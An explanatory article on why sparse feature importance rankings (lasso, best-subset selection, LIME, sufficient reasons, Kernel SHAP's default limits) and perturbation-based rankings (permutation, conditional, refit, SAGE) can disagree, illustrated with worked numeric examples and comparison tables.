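# Agreement between sparse and perturbation-based feature importance rankings

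## What the two kinds of importance ranking measure

A feature importance ranking orders a predictive model's input variables, or features, by how much they matter. Analysts use these rankings to check which features a model relies on, decide which measurements are worth paying for, and sometimes learn about the process that generated the data. Sparse and perturbation rankings often differ, and both can be correct, because their scores measure different things. A sparse method gives most features a score of exactly zero and ranks the few that remain. A perturbation method alters the features one at a time and ranks them by how much the model's loss or output changes. For example, a sparse method may keep only five of a model's hundred features, even though perturbation shows that sixty of them affect its loss or output.

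A model here is a function that turns a row of feature values into a prediction of some target, Y. A loss function measures the size of each error, and squared error, for example, is the squared difference between target and prediction. Analysts usually care about the average loss on new cases, which they estimate on held-out data (rows kept out of training). The choice of rows also affects importance scores. According to *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French survey of explanation methods for insurance, perturbing a feature on the training rows shows how much the model relies on it, while perturbing it on held-out rows shows how much it helps on new cases. A model that has memorised noise in a feature may rely heavily on that feature without predicting new cases any better.

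Explanations also differ in scope. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes local methods, which explain a single prediction, from global methods, which explain the whole model or the process behind the data. For example, a local method would explain why a bank's model refused one applicant, while a global method would explain what drives its refusals in general. Sparse explanations can be local or global.

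The best-known perturbation score, permutation importance, is global. Leo Breiman introduced it for random forests, which are averages of many decision trees, but it works for any model. The analyst measures a trained model's loss, shuffles one feature's values across rows, and measures the loss again without retraining. The rise in loss is the feature's score. Shuffling preserves the feature's distribution but breaks its connection with the target and with every other feature. Two related scores each change one step. For conditional importance, the analyst redraws the feature's values from its distribution given the other features, and for refit importance, the analyst retrains the model without the feature.

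Ewald and colleagues report the permutation score as the loss after shuffling minus the loss before, while Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, report it as the ratio of the two. For a single model, both versions rank the features in the same order because the original loss is constant, but the ratio is undefined if the model makes no errors.

The lasso, the standard example of a sparse ranking method, is a linear regression with a penalty that shrinks many coefficients to exactly zero. After putting all features on a common scale, the analyst ranks those with nonzero coefficients by coefficient size.

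### Shuffling a feature in a linear model

For linear models there is an exact formula for the permutation score. Let feature j have coefficient b, and let e be the model's error on some row, the target minus the prediction. Shuffling replaces the row's value x with a value x′ from another row. The prediction moves by b(x′ − x), so the error becomes e − b(x′ − x), and the squared error becomes

e² − 2b·e·(x′ − x) + b²(x′ − x)²

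Averaged over rows, e² is just the old loss. The average of (x′ − x)² is twice the variance of the feature, because x and x′ are independent draws from the same distribution. The middle term averages to 2b times the covariance between the error and the feature. That covariance is zero on the rows to which a least-squares regression was fitted, and close to zero on new rows if there was plenty of training data. Without it, what shuffling adds to the loss is

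**permutation importance of j = 2 × b² × variance of feature j**

With a coefficient of 3 and a variance of 4, shuffling adds 72.

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, prove this for jointly normal data. They also prove the more general result that in an additive model, which sums a separate function of each feature, a feature's score is twice the variance of its own term. Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, also derive the linear formula and report its square root. Both papers assume that the model equals the true regression function, which is a slightly stronger assumption than the derivation needs.

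Changing a feature's units does not change its permutation score, because the coefficient changes to offset the change in variance. The permutation ranking of a linear model is therefore the ranking by absolute coefficient after standardising the features. The formula does not include the correlation between features, so correlation can affect the score only through the fitted coefficient.

### A feature and its exact copy

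The smallest case in which the rankings disagree has two features and no noise. Y equals X1, X1 has variance 1, and X2 is an exact copy of X1. Any weighted sum of X1 and X2 whose weights add up to 1 predicts Y perfectly.

| Model | Loss | Permutation score of X1 | Permutation score of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (X1 + X2)/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2·X1 − X2 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

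These four models give identical predictions on every row the data could contain. Yet their permutation scores differ on which feature matters and by how much, and the total ranges from 1 to 10. This is an extreme case of a point Fisher and colleagues stress about real data: many models may predict almost equally well, and a feature that is important to one accurate model may be unimportant to another.

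A sparse method that uses as few features as possible keeps either X1 or X2 and gives the other zero, though nothing in the data favours either choice. Refit importance, by contrast, is zero for both, because a model refitted without one feature can use the other without any increase in loss. Removing both raises the loss from 0 to 1, the variance of Y.

Bladen and colleagues describe importance as ambiguous between importance to a given model and importance to the prediction task. In the table's example, "X1 is important" is true in the first sense, because the averaging model is sensitive to X1, but not in the second, because the task can be done without it.

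### Strong and weak relevance

Machine learning has had a vocabulary for this since the 1990s. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, argued that a plain division into relevant and irrelevant features is too coarse, and Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, developed the distinction that later work adopted:

- A feature is **strongly relevant** if it carries information about the target that all the other features together do not supply.
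- It is **weakly relevant** if it is not strongly relevant, but adds information to at least one subset of the other features (possibly the empty one).
- Otherwise it is **irrelevant**.

Their example uses five yes-or-no features. The target is the exclusive-or of X1 and X2, which is true when exactly one of them is true. X4 is the negation of X2, and X5 is the negation of X3. X1 is strongly relevant because no other feature can replace it. X2 and X4 are weakly relevant because each can replace the other. X3 and X5 are irrelevant. In the copied-feature case, both features are weakly relevant and neither is strongly relevant, although together they determine Y completely.

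Ewald and colleagues express much the same idea through two kinds of association. A feature has a marginal (or unconditional) association with the target if knowing it alone improves the prediction. It has a conditional association, given all the other features, if it still improves the prediction once those are known, which is the same as strong relevance. Neither kind implies the other. Each copy in the example above has a marginal association with Y but no conditional one. If the target is the exclusive-or of two independent fair coins, each coin has a conditional association but no marginal one, because the two coins together determine the target but either alone is useless for predicting it. A doctor with a panel of biomarkers might want to know both kinds, since marginal association bears on which markers go with the disease and conditional association bears on which tests the clinic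 could stop ordering.

These definitions lead to two goals for feature selection, which Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007) called the minimal-optimal and all-relevant problems in *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time*. The minimal-optimal problem is to find a smallest set of features that predicts as well as all of them. The all-relevant problem is to find every strongly or weakly relevant feature, including redundant ones.

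There are reasons to prefer a minimal feature set and reasons to prefer one with all relevant features. Nilsson and colleagues simulated ten features in five pairs, where the second feature in each pair was a noisy copy of the first and added no information. A linear classifier trained on the five useful features had lower error than one trained on all ten, at sample sizes from 10 to 100, so redundant features can increase error when data are scarce. Mnich and Rudnicki (2018), in *All-relevant feature selection using multidimensional filters with exhaustive search*, argue for finding all relevant features, using a hypothetical genetic mechanism. Three genes, each only modestly more active, jointly repress a fourth gene that causes the trait under study. As a side effect, the three genes also change the activity of a fifth by orders of magnitude. The fifth gene is the best predictor of the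 fourth, so a minimal set may contain only the fifth. A biologist who studied only that set would miss the three genes that drive the mechanism.

Nilsson and colleagues prove that the minimal-optimal set is unique and contains only strongly relevant features when the data distribution is strictly positive, which roughly means that no combination of feature values is impossible. They argue that measurement noise makes most real data satisfy this condition. The example violates it because X2 is an exact copy of X1, so the two can never differ. It therefore has two minimal-optimal sets, one for each feature, and no strongly relevant feature. In general, a minimal set contains every strongly relevant feature and possibly some weakly relevant ones (Sutera, Châtel and colleagues, 2017, *Random Subspace with Trees for Feature Selection Under Memory Constraints*). Adding a little noise to X2 restores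 uniqueness in theory, because X1 becomes the only feature that predicts perfectly, but an analyst with a few hundred rows and a noisy target might not be able to tell which feature predicts better.

### What each ranking approximates

A sparse ranking approximates the minimal-optimal set, but only loosely, because a real method works with a limited class of models and a finite sample. Kohavi and John give an example in which the target is true when X3 is true or when X1 and X2 both are, so all three features are relevant. But if the model must be a conjunction (conditions joined by "and"), the best one uses X3 alone and is right 87.5% of the time. Adding either of the other features makes it less accurate. Small samples can also lead a method to select a useless feature. Kohavi and John point out that an algorithm that looks for the fewest features sufficient to determine every label in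 a medical training set will select the patient's social security number, which is unique to each patient but doesn't help predict labels for new patients.

The perturbation ranking does not correspond to the all-relevant set, although it tends to give many features a score above zero. Any perturbation test of a fixed model gives zero to a feature that the model does not use, however informative the feature is. For the model X1 in the table, the copy of X1 gets a score of zero even though it predicts Y perfectly.

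Nilsson and colleagues count a feature as relevant to a classifier if replacing its value with an independent draw from the same distribution sometimes changes the classifier's output, which is what shuffling tests. They define the minimal-optimal set as the features relevant, in this sense, to the best possible classifier. For strictly positive data, permuting the inputs to this classifier would therefore give non-zero scores to exactly the minimal-optimal set and zero to every redundant feature. When a permutation test on a real model gives many redundant features non-zero scores, this is because training spread the model's reliance over them, not because the test detects everything informative in the data.

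Permutation importance can also give an irrelevant feature a substantial score. Ewald and colleagues construct a target that is independent of X1, make X2 an exact copy of X1, and take the model X1 − X2. On unshuffled rows the two terms cancel and the model always predicts zero, which is the best prediction available. Shuffling X1 breaks the cancellation and adds 2 to the loss, in line with the formula. Ordinary training can produce the same problem. In their simulation, a linear model trained on 7,000 rows learned the term 0.36·X1 − 0.36·X2 for two nearly identical features unrelated to the target, and permutation importance rated both as relevant. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows for linear models that the permutation score of a useless feature correlated with others does not shrink to zero as the test set grows. Extra test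 rows make the estimate of the offsetting coefficients' effect more precise, but they don't change the trained model.

A non-zero permutation score is therefore good evidence that the model relies on the feature, but weaker evidence about the data. It supports a claim of marginal association between the feature and the target only under further assumptions, such as that the feature is independent of the other features given the target.

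### Sparse models and sparse explanations

"Sparse" can describe the model or the explanation, and the comparison between rankings depends on which. Suppose an analyst fits a lasso that keeps five features, then computes permutation importance for that same model. The other features have coefficient zero, so by the linear formula their permutation scores are also zero. If the features are standardised and the covariance term is negligible, both methods also rank the five kept features in the same order. This agreement is nearly automatic, so it gives no independent support to the selection. If the analyst instead computes permutation importance for a random forest trained on the same data, the rankings may differ, but they describe two different models, and the table shows how far two equally accurate models can diverge.

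An analyst can explain a dense model, which uses many features, by fitting a simpler surrogate model that approximates its predictions with only a few. Only in this case can the explanation list few features while permuting the dense model's inputs shows that many matter.

The simplest example is again a copied feature, where X2 always equals X1 in the data. Let the dense model be (X1 + X2)/2, and let the surrogate, which may use only one feature, be X1. The surrogate matches the dense model's predictions exactly on every real row, so it is a perfect explanation by the usual test of fidelity, yet it gives X2 a score of zero. Permuting each feature in the dense model gives both a score of 0.5. The scores differ only because shuffling creates rows that never occur in the data. For example, on a row with X1 = 1 and X2 = −1, the surrogate predicts 1 and the dense model predicts 0.

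## How to produce a sparse ranking

An analyst can often use the same fitting procedure to produce a sparse model of the target or a sparse surrogate for another model.

### The lasso and its exact zeros

The lasso chooses the coefficients b₁ to bₚ of a linear model to minimise

**½ × average squared error + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₚ|)**

The penalty λ sets how much each unit of a coefficient's absolute value adds to the lasso's loss. The lasso is ordinary least squares at λ = 0, and every coefficient is zero once λ is large enough.

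To see why the lasso sets some coefficients to exactly zero, suppose that the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Each coefficient can then be found separately. If least squares would give a feature the coefficient c, the lasso picks the b that minimises ½(b − c)² + λ|b|. Suppose c is positive and start from b = 0. Raising b slightly lowers the first term at rate c and raises the second at rate λ. If c is no larger than λ, raising b doesn't reduce the total, so b stays at zero. If c is larger, b grows until the rate at which the first term falls, c − b, has dropped to λ, which gives b = c − λ. This rule, called soft-thresholding, moves every coefficient towards zero by λ and stops at zero. Ridge regression, which penalises b² instead, produces no exact zeros because the slope of b² is zero at b = 0, so a small step away from zero adds almost nothing to the penalty.

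The table shows soft-thresholding applied to five such features. The last column gives the full least-squares model's permutation scores, which are 2c² by the formula for linear models.

| Feature | Least squares | Lasso, λ = 0.42 | Lasso, λ = 0.5 | Permutation score, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| X2 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| X3 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.50 |
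| X4 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.405 |
| X5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

The rankings agree on the order of the features but not on how many matter. Permutation gives all five a score above zero, while the lasso keeps four or two, depending on the penalty the analyst chooses. Raising the penalty slightly, from 0.42 to 0.5, removes X3 and X4, although their permutation scores are a quarter and a fifth of the top score.

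Shrinkage also distorts the relative sizes of the coefficients. X1's coefficient is about twice X4's under least squares and about nineteen times X4's at λ = 0.42. To report sizes as well as an order, an analyst can use the lasso only to select features, then refit the model on those features by least squares. In this example, refitting restores the coefficients to 1.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45.

Permuting each feature in the lasso model itself ranks the features in the same order as the size of their coefficients, even when the covariance term in the permutation formula is not negligible. On the training rows, the covariance between the lasso's error and any feature it keeps has magnitude λ and the same sign as that feature's coefficient, b. For standardised features, the permutation score is therefore 2b² + 2λ|b|, which increases with |b| whether or not the features are correlated.

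Lasso rankings depend on the units of the predictors, but permutation scores do not. Suppose X3 is recorded in units that make its values ten times larger. Its least-squares coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so the penalty for keeping it is a tenth as large. At λ = 0.42, its effect per standard deviation is now 0.458 instead of 0.08, and X3 ranks above X2. If its values were ten times smaller, the lasso would drop it. If converting metres to centimetres changes a sparse ranking, the analyst probably forgot to standardise the predictors.

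The value of λ also depends on how the software scales the objective. The Python library scikit-learn uses the form above, as the copy of its code on GitVerse shows. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) adds the penalty to the total squared error rather than to half the mean, so with 1,000 rows its λ would have to be 840 to match 0.42 here.

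### Best-subset selection

Best-subset selection limits the number of features directly. The analyst sets a size k, and the method finds the k features whose least-squares fit has the smallest squared error. In the five-feature example with k = 2, it keeps X1 and X2 at their full values of 1.0 and 0.6.

Finding the best subset of features is computationally hard. Thirty features have about a billion subsets, and no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in general. Hastie and colleagues recall that statisticians long considered it unsolvable beyond thirty-odd features, until Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2016) reformulated it for modern optimisation software, which can handle hundreds or even thousands of features. A faster substitute, forward stepwise selection, starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit.

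Simulations by Hastie and colleagues suggest that the lasso is more than an approximation to best-subset selection. Best-subset selection generally predicted better when the signal was strong relative to the noise, but the lasso generally predicted better when the signal was weak, because shrinkage makes the estimates less variable. They regard weak signals as the usual case because, in their experience, a model of noisy observational data rarely explains half the variance, and a fifth may be more typical. A version of the relaxed lasso, which averages the lasso's coefficients with the least-squares coefficients for the same features, performed best overall.

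Best-subset selection does not always yield a ranking. Let X1 and X2 be independent with variance 1, let Y = X1 + X2, and let X3 be Y plus independent noise of variance 0.5. The best single feature is X3, which explains 80% of the variance of Y, while X1 and X2 each explain 50%. The best pair is X1 and X2, which together explain all of it. X3 is therefore the top feature at size one and absent at size two. Forward stepwise selection does give an order because it never removes a feature, but for the same reason it would keep X3 at every later size.

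### Several orders from one fit

A single lasso fit can give more than one ranking. The analyst can order features by coefficient, by coefficient times the feature's value on a particular row, or by when they enter the lasso path, which is the sequence of solutions as the penalty λ falls towards zero. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) lists the last two among the ways to rank features from a local surrogate.

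According to Efron, Hastie and colleagues (2004), in *Rejoinder to "Least Angle Regression" by Efron et al*, their algorithm finds the whole path with about as much computation as one least-squares fit, because the coefficients change linearly between the points where the set of features changes. If the features are uncorrelated and standardised, each enters when λ falls to the size of its least-squares coefficient, so they enter in order from the largest coefficient to the smallest.

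When features are correlated, ranking them by the order in which they enter the lasso can give a different result from ranking them by coefficient size. In the example where X3 is a noisy copy of Y, X3 enters the lasso on standardised features first because it has the highest correlation with the target. X1 and X2 enter together later, and from then on X3's coefficient shrinks. At λ = 0.1, the coefficients are 0.82 for both X1 and X2 and 0.13 for X3, so X3 ranks last by coefficient size even though it entered first.

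Multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value gives a ranking that varies from row to row. In the five-feature lasso at λ = 0.42, a row with values 0.1, −2, 1, 3 and 0.5 gives products of 0.058, −0.36, 0.08, 0.09 and 0. In absolute value, X2 comes first and X1 comes last among the four kept features. X1 has the largest coefficient, but its value on this row is close to average, so it hardly moves the prediction. Because this order explains only one prediction, the coefficient order on standardised features is the right one to compare with a global permutation ranking.

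### LIME: a sparse surrogate around one input

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a widely used way to explain one prediction of a complicated model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for text and images:

1. Describe the input by switches that people can understand, such as the presence or absence of each word, or of each patch of an image.
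2. Create thousands of altered inputs by turning off random sets of switches.
3. Run the model on each altered input and record its output.
4. Weight each altered input by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Select K switches with the lasso path, then fit their coefficients by weighted least squares to the recorded outputs.

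The K coefficients are the explanation. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, gives the example of a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME's list included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Even from a short list, a reader could see that the classifier relied on a coincidence in the training data.

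Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses. They trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, set K to 10, and found that LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME finds the words that sparse models use, but it is weak evidence for models that use hundreds of words, because a list of ten must omit most of them.

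A surrogate fitted only to real rows can match the copied-feature model (X1 + X2)/2 perfectly with X1 alone. LIME cannot, because for tabular data it draws each feature's values separately, so the two copies take different values in its samples. With K = 2, it would give both features the same weight. With K = 1, it must drop one, and the R² (the share of variance explained) on the samples falls to about 0.5. The dropped feature's zero weight then comes from the limit on K, as the poor fit shows.

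A low R² can also mean that no linear surrogate would fit well. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a model may have no faithful linear explanation if it is highly non-linear even near the input, and they suggest reporting an estimate of the fit to the user. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also lists as a drawback that the sparse local approximation can be very different from the network. An extreme case is a model that computes the exclusive-or of two yes-or-no features. If its four input combinations have equal weight, the best linear surrogate gives both features a coefficient of zero and has an R² of zero. The output depends only on these two features, but an analyst who read only the coefficients would conclude that neither matters.

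LIME uses random samples, so running it twice on the same input can also produce different lists. Goldwasser and Hooker show this for the top five features on a census income dataset. Drawing more samples until the list stops changing fixes this, but it doesn't show whether a sparse selection stays the same after retraining on new data.

To compare LIME with permutation importance, an analyst has to combine many local explanations into a global ranking. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues score each word by summing its absolute weights over all explained documents and taking the square root. The resulting ranking may no longer be sparse, because a hundred explanations of ten words each can include up to a thousand different words.

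### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of features that preserves a model's prediction when those features keep their values and the rest change. The aim is usually to find the smallest such set. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three versions, which differ in what happens to the other features:

- In a **baseline** sufficient reason, the other features take fixed reference values, such as zero.
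- In a **probabilistic** one, they take random values from some distribution, and the predicted class must stay the same with at least a stated probability.
- In a **robust** one, the class must stay the same for every value they could take within some range.

The choice of version can change which features are sufficient. Suppose a classifier predicts "yes" when 1.0·X1 + 0.6·X2 + 0.5·X3 + 0.45·X4 + 0.4·X5 is positive, and all five features equal 1 on the row being explained. If the other features are set to a baseline of zero, any single feature is a sufficient reason, even X5, because its term alone keeps the sum positive. If the others are independently 1 or −1 with equal chance, fixing X1 preserves the "yes" in 13 of the 16 combinations, or 81% of the time, and X1 is the only single feature that passes a threshold of 80%. If the others can take any value between −1 and 1, no single feature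 is enough. The smallest robust sets are then X1 with X2 and X1 with X3, while X1 with X4 falls just short.

This example also shows that there can be more than one smallest set and that a set does not rank the features in it. To get a ranking, an analyst can find a sufficient reason for each of many rows and count how often each feature appears in those reasons.

Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, even in the baseline version, so no efficient general algorithm is known or expected. The robust and probabilistic versions are thought to be even harder. Practical methods therefore use heuristics and may return larger sets than necessary. They also test the model on mixtures of original and replacement values that may look unlike any real input, so a set may pass or fail only because the model behaves oddly on such inputs.

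To get around both problems, Bassan and colleagues train networks to output a small sufficient set along with each prediction. The training penalises wrong predictions, sets that fail to preserve the prediction, and large sets. They report that this produces small, faithful sets much more efficiently than methods that search for them after training, with comparable predictive performance. But an analyst who needs to explain a network already in use would have to replace it with one trained this way.

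### Choosing the penalty or the number of features

Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation. They split the rows into, say, ten parts, fit the lasso on nine of them at many values of λ, and measure the loss on the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, then pick the λ with the lowest average loss. This is sensible for prediction, but it does not aim for a short list, because any feature that improves prediction enough to offset the extra estimation error tends to stay in.

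Cross-validation is even less likely to produce a short list for a surrogate. An analyst can query the explained model as often as needed, and most models return the same output for the same input. With enough samples, even weak features are worth keeping. A surrogate explanation is therefore usually short because someone limited its length for the reader's benefit. Ribeiro and colleagues used a constant K and left the choice of other values to future work.

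Another approach is to plot accuracy against the number of features and look for the point where the curve flattens, though sometimes there isn't one. Suppose the target in the five-feature example also contains noise of variance 4. The best models with one to five features then explain 17%, 23%, 27%, 30% and 33% of the variance. Each extra feature helps a little less than the one before, so the curve gives no clear reason to choose two, three or four features.

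Hahn and Carvalho (2014), in *Decoupling Shrinkage and Selection in Bayesian Linear Models*, give a rule for picking a point on this curve. They first fit a Bayesian regression with all the features, which gives a probability distribution over the coefficients instead of one estimate. They then use a variant of the lasso to approximate the full model's predictions with fewer and fewer features. For each smaller model, they calculate a 90% interval for the share of variance it explains. They report the smallest model whose interval contains the full model's average share.

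On US crime data with 47 observations and 15 variables, the rule selected the same seven variables under three different prior distributions. A more common Bayesian rule, which keeps every variable with at least a 50% probability of belonging in the model, selected eleven variables under one prior and seven under another. The eleven variables explained 85.4% of the variance in the data used for fitting, and the seven explained 82.6%.

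Unlike a preset K, the rule shows how much accuracy a short list loses. But the length of the list depends on the amount of data as well as on the features. With 47 observations the intervals are wide, so a model can lose some accuracy and still pass. With far more data the intervals narrow, and the rule keeps weaker features. In the five-feature example, it would keep all five if the sample were large enough. The rule leaves out features when the data cannot clearly detect the loss from removing them, and some of these features may still have substantial permutation scores in the full model. The 90% level is also a convention, as Hahn and Carvalho acknowledge.

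### Package defaults that limit the list

Many analysts use the software's default K instead of choosing their own. The documentation for the LIME Python package and for SHAP gives the following defaults.

| Method | Default limit | How it selects features |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, tabular data and text | 10 features | Largest absolute weight × value in a fit with all features |
| LIME, images | 100,000 patches, in practice no limit | As above |
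| Kernel SHAP, version 0.47.0 onwards | 10 features | Lasso |
| Kernel SHAP, earlier versions | No fixed number | Lasso in some cases, otherwise no selection |

By default, LIME uses forward selection if the user asks for six features or fewer, and the weight-times-value rule if the user asks for more. The lasso path, which the original paper used, is available as an option. The final fit uses ridge regression, which produces no zeros, so all the sparsity comes from the selection step. For images, a separate display function shows only five patches by default, even though the explanation contains more. The R version has no default number of features, according to its CRAN manual, so users have to choose one.

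Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features according to how much each one adds, on average, when it joins different subsets of the others. A model that uses fifty features will generally have fifty non-zero Shapley values for a prediction, but since version 0.47.0, SHAP's implementation of Kernel SHAP has kept only ten by default. Earlier versions applied a lasso when the sampling covered less than 20% of all possible subsets of features, which at the default sample size meant models with 14 features or more. Two analysts with the same model and data can therefore get lists of different lengths if they installed different versions.

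The limit can also change the values of the features that remain, because SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. If twenty features each contribute 1 and the limit is ten, the ten that remain must have values of about 2 each. Users can avoid this by setting the limit to the number of features in the model. In Alibi, another Python library with Kernel SHAP, they can turn the selection off by setting the same option to 0 or False, according to Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documentation.

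The clearest sign that a setting determined a list's length is that every explanation has the same number of features, especially if that number is ten. An analyst can check by doubling the limit. If the added features have weights close to those of the last features on the original list, as X4 and X5 would if the five-feature example were cut at three, the cut-off did not separate important features from unimportant ones. If the added weights are close to zero and the surrogate's R² barely rises, the short list is a reasonable description of the model near that input.

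## How to produce a perturbation ranking

A perturbation method scores every feature, so the analyst doesn't have to decide how many to keep. The scores depend on four other choices:

1. Keep the trained model fixed, or train it again without the feature.
2. In a fixed model, replace the feature's values with shuffled values, with draws from its distribution given the other features, or with a constant baseline.
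3. Score the rise in the loss, or the change in the output.
4. Alter features one at a time, or in groups.

*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the R package of the same name on a simulated dataset simple enough that most of these scores can be worked out by hand. The dataset has four normally distributed features with variance 1. X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.8, while X3 and X4 are independent of each other and of the first two. The target is Y = 2·X1 + X3 plus a little noise, so the model with the lowest expected loss is 2·X1 + X3. X2 is informative about Y only because it is correlated with X1, and X4 carries no information about Y.

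### Replacing one feature in a fixed model

For permutation importance, the analyst shuffles feature j across the held-out rows. Each shuffle gives a slightly different score, so the analyst repeats it several times and averages the results:

**permutation importance of j = average loss with j shuffled − average loss with the real values**

The formula for linear models gives the best possible model scores of 8 for X1, 2 for X3, and zero for X2 and X4. Burk and colleagues trained a random forest on the same kind of data and got scores of 6.67 for X1, 1.82 for X3, 0.15 for X2 and 0.00002 for X4. The forest relies slightly on X2, probably because some of its trees split on X2 instead of X1.

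X1's score of 8 is larger than the variance of Y, which is about 5. After shuffling X1, the model does worse than if it always predicted the average of Y, because its predictions use the wrong values of X1. Permutation scores are therefore not shares of the variance explained, and they don't add up to a meaningful total.

For conditional importance, redrawn values take the place of shuffled ones:

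**conditional importance of j = average loss with j redrawn given the others − average loss with the real values**

On a row where X2 is 2, for example, the new values of X1 have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The redrawn X1 keeps its correlation with X2 but has no other connection to Y. In a linear model, the score is 2 × b² × the variance of feature j that the other features don't explain. That variance is 0.36 for X1, so X1's score falls from 8 to 2.88, while X3's stays at 2.

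Conditional importance keeps the altered rows realistic, but the analyst has to estimate how each feature depends on the others. The simplest way is to regress the feature on the rest and add a random residual to the prediction. Burk and colleagues compare several samplers. A Gaussian sampler is fast but assumes that the features are jointly normal, so it handles only continuous features. Samplers based on trees or adversarial random forests also handle categorical features, but adversarial random forests take more time and memory. If the sampler is poor, the importance scores are unreliable even when the predictive model is excellent.

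A constant baseline needs no random draws, but the score depends on the constant. In a least-squares model, setting a feature with coefficient b to the constant a raises the squared error by b² × (variance + (mean − a)²). If a is the feature's mean, the score is half the permutation score, so the ranking is the same. If a is zero and the feature is a temperature with mean 20 and variance 25, the score is 17 times as large as with the mean. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit while keeping a at zero would change the score again.

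### Refitting without the feature

Refit importance, or LOCO, compares two trained models:

**refit importance of j = average loss of a model trained without j − average loss of the full model**

Both models use the same algorithm, settings and held-out rows. In the example, a model without X1 can use X2 to recover part of the lost information, so deleting X1 raises the loss by 4 × 0.36 = 1.44. Deleting X3 raises it by 1, and deleting X1 and X2 together raises it by 4.

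These scores are exactly half the conditional ones. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* that this always holds for the best possible model under squared loss. A model that lacks X1 predicts the average over the values X1 might have taken, so its error includes the real value's deviation from that average. A redrawn X1 adds its own random deviation, which doubles the added error. If the analyst averages the predictions over many redraws before computing the loss, the extra error disappears and the result approaches refit importance without refitting.

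In theory, conditional and refit importance should therefore rank features the same way. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue against the usual division of methods into those that perturb, those that average out and those that refit, because all three can estimate the same quantity. With real models the estimates differ, and in their experiments the refit scores varied more from run to run. A forest retrained without X1 may also use X2 in ways the original did not, so a refit score describes the training algorithm and the data more than it describes one trained model.

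### Testing features in coalitions

A feature's effect can depend on which other features the model already has. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, allow for this by averaging over subsets, or coalitions, of features. If v(S) is the value of coalition S and there are p features, the score is

**score of j = sum over all S without j of |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! × [v(S with j) − v(S)]**

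The weight is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before j. The score is therefore the average gain from adding j when features are added in random order.

SHAP and SAGE define v differently. For SHAP, v(S) is the model's expected output for one row when it knows only the features in S. The SHAP values for a row explain that one prediction, and analysts usually get a global ranking by averaging their absolute values over many rows. For SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), v(S) is a reduction in loss:

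**v(S) = loss when predicting the average − loss when the model knows only S**

SAGE values add up to the model's total improvement over predicting the average, which is 5 in the example.

The model still needs values for the features outside S, so both methods average its prediction over possible values. Marginal SAGE draws these values independently of the features in S, as shuffling does, while conditional SAGE draws them from their distribution given the features in S.

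X2's score depends on whether SAGE is marginal or conditional. Under marginal SAGE, X2 scores zero because knowing it never changes the prediction of a model that ignores it. Under conditional SAGE, knowing X2 reveals something about X1. X2 alone reduces the loss by 2.56, X1 alone by 4, and the two together by 4. Adding X2 therefore reduces the loss by 2.56 if it is added before X1 and by nothing if it is added after, so its score is the average, 1.28. Adding X1 reduces the loss by 4 if it is added first and by 1.44 if it is added second, so its score is 2.72.

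The table gives every score for the best possible model, 2·X1 + X3.

| Score | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 2.88 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Refit | 1.44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal SAGE | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional SAGE | 2.72 | 1.28 | 1 | 0 |
| Average absolute SHAP (marginal) | 1.60 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

Conditional SAGE ranks X2, which the model doesn't use, above X3, which it does. The other methods agree on the order but not on the relative scores. X1's score is four times X3's under permutation but only 1.44 times under refitting. If the correlation were 0.9 instead of 0.8, X1's refit score would be 0.76, and X3 would rank first under refitting.

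### What each method costs

The costs below are for p features, with r repeats of each shuffle or redraw.

| Method | Model fits | Predictions per held-out row |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1 | 1 + p × r |
| Conditional | 1, plus a sampler | 1 + p × r |
| Refit | p + 1 | 1 from each model |
| SAGE, exact | 1 | 2^p coalitions × draws per coalition |
| SAGE, m random orderings | 1 | (1 + p × m) coalitions × draws per coalition |

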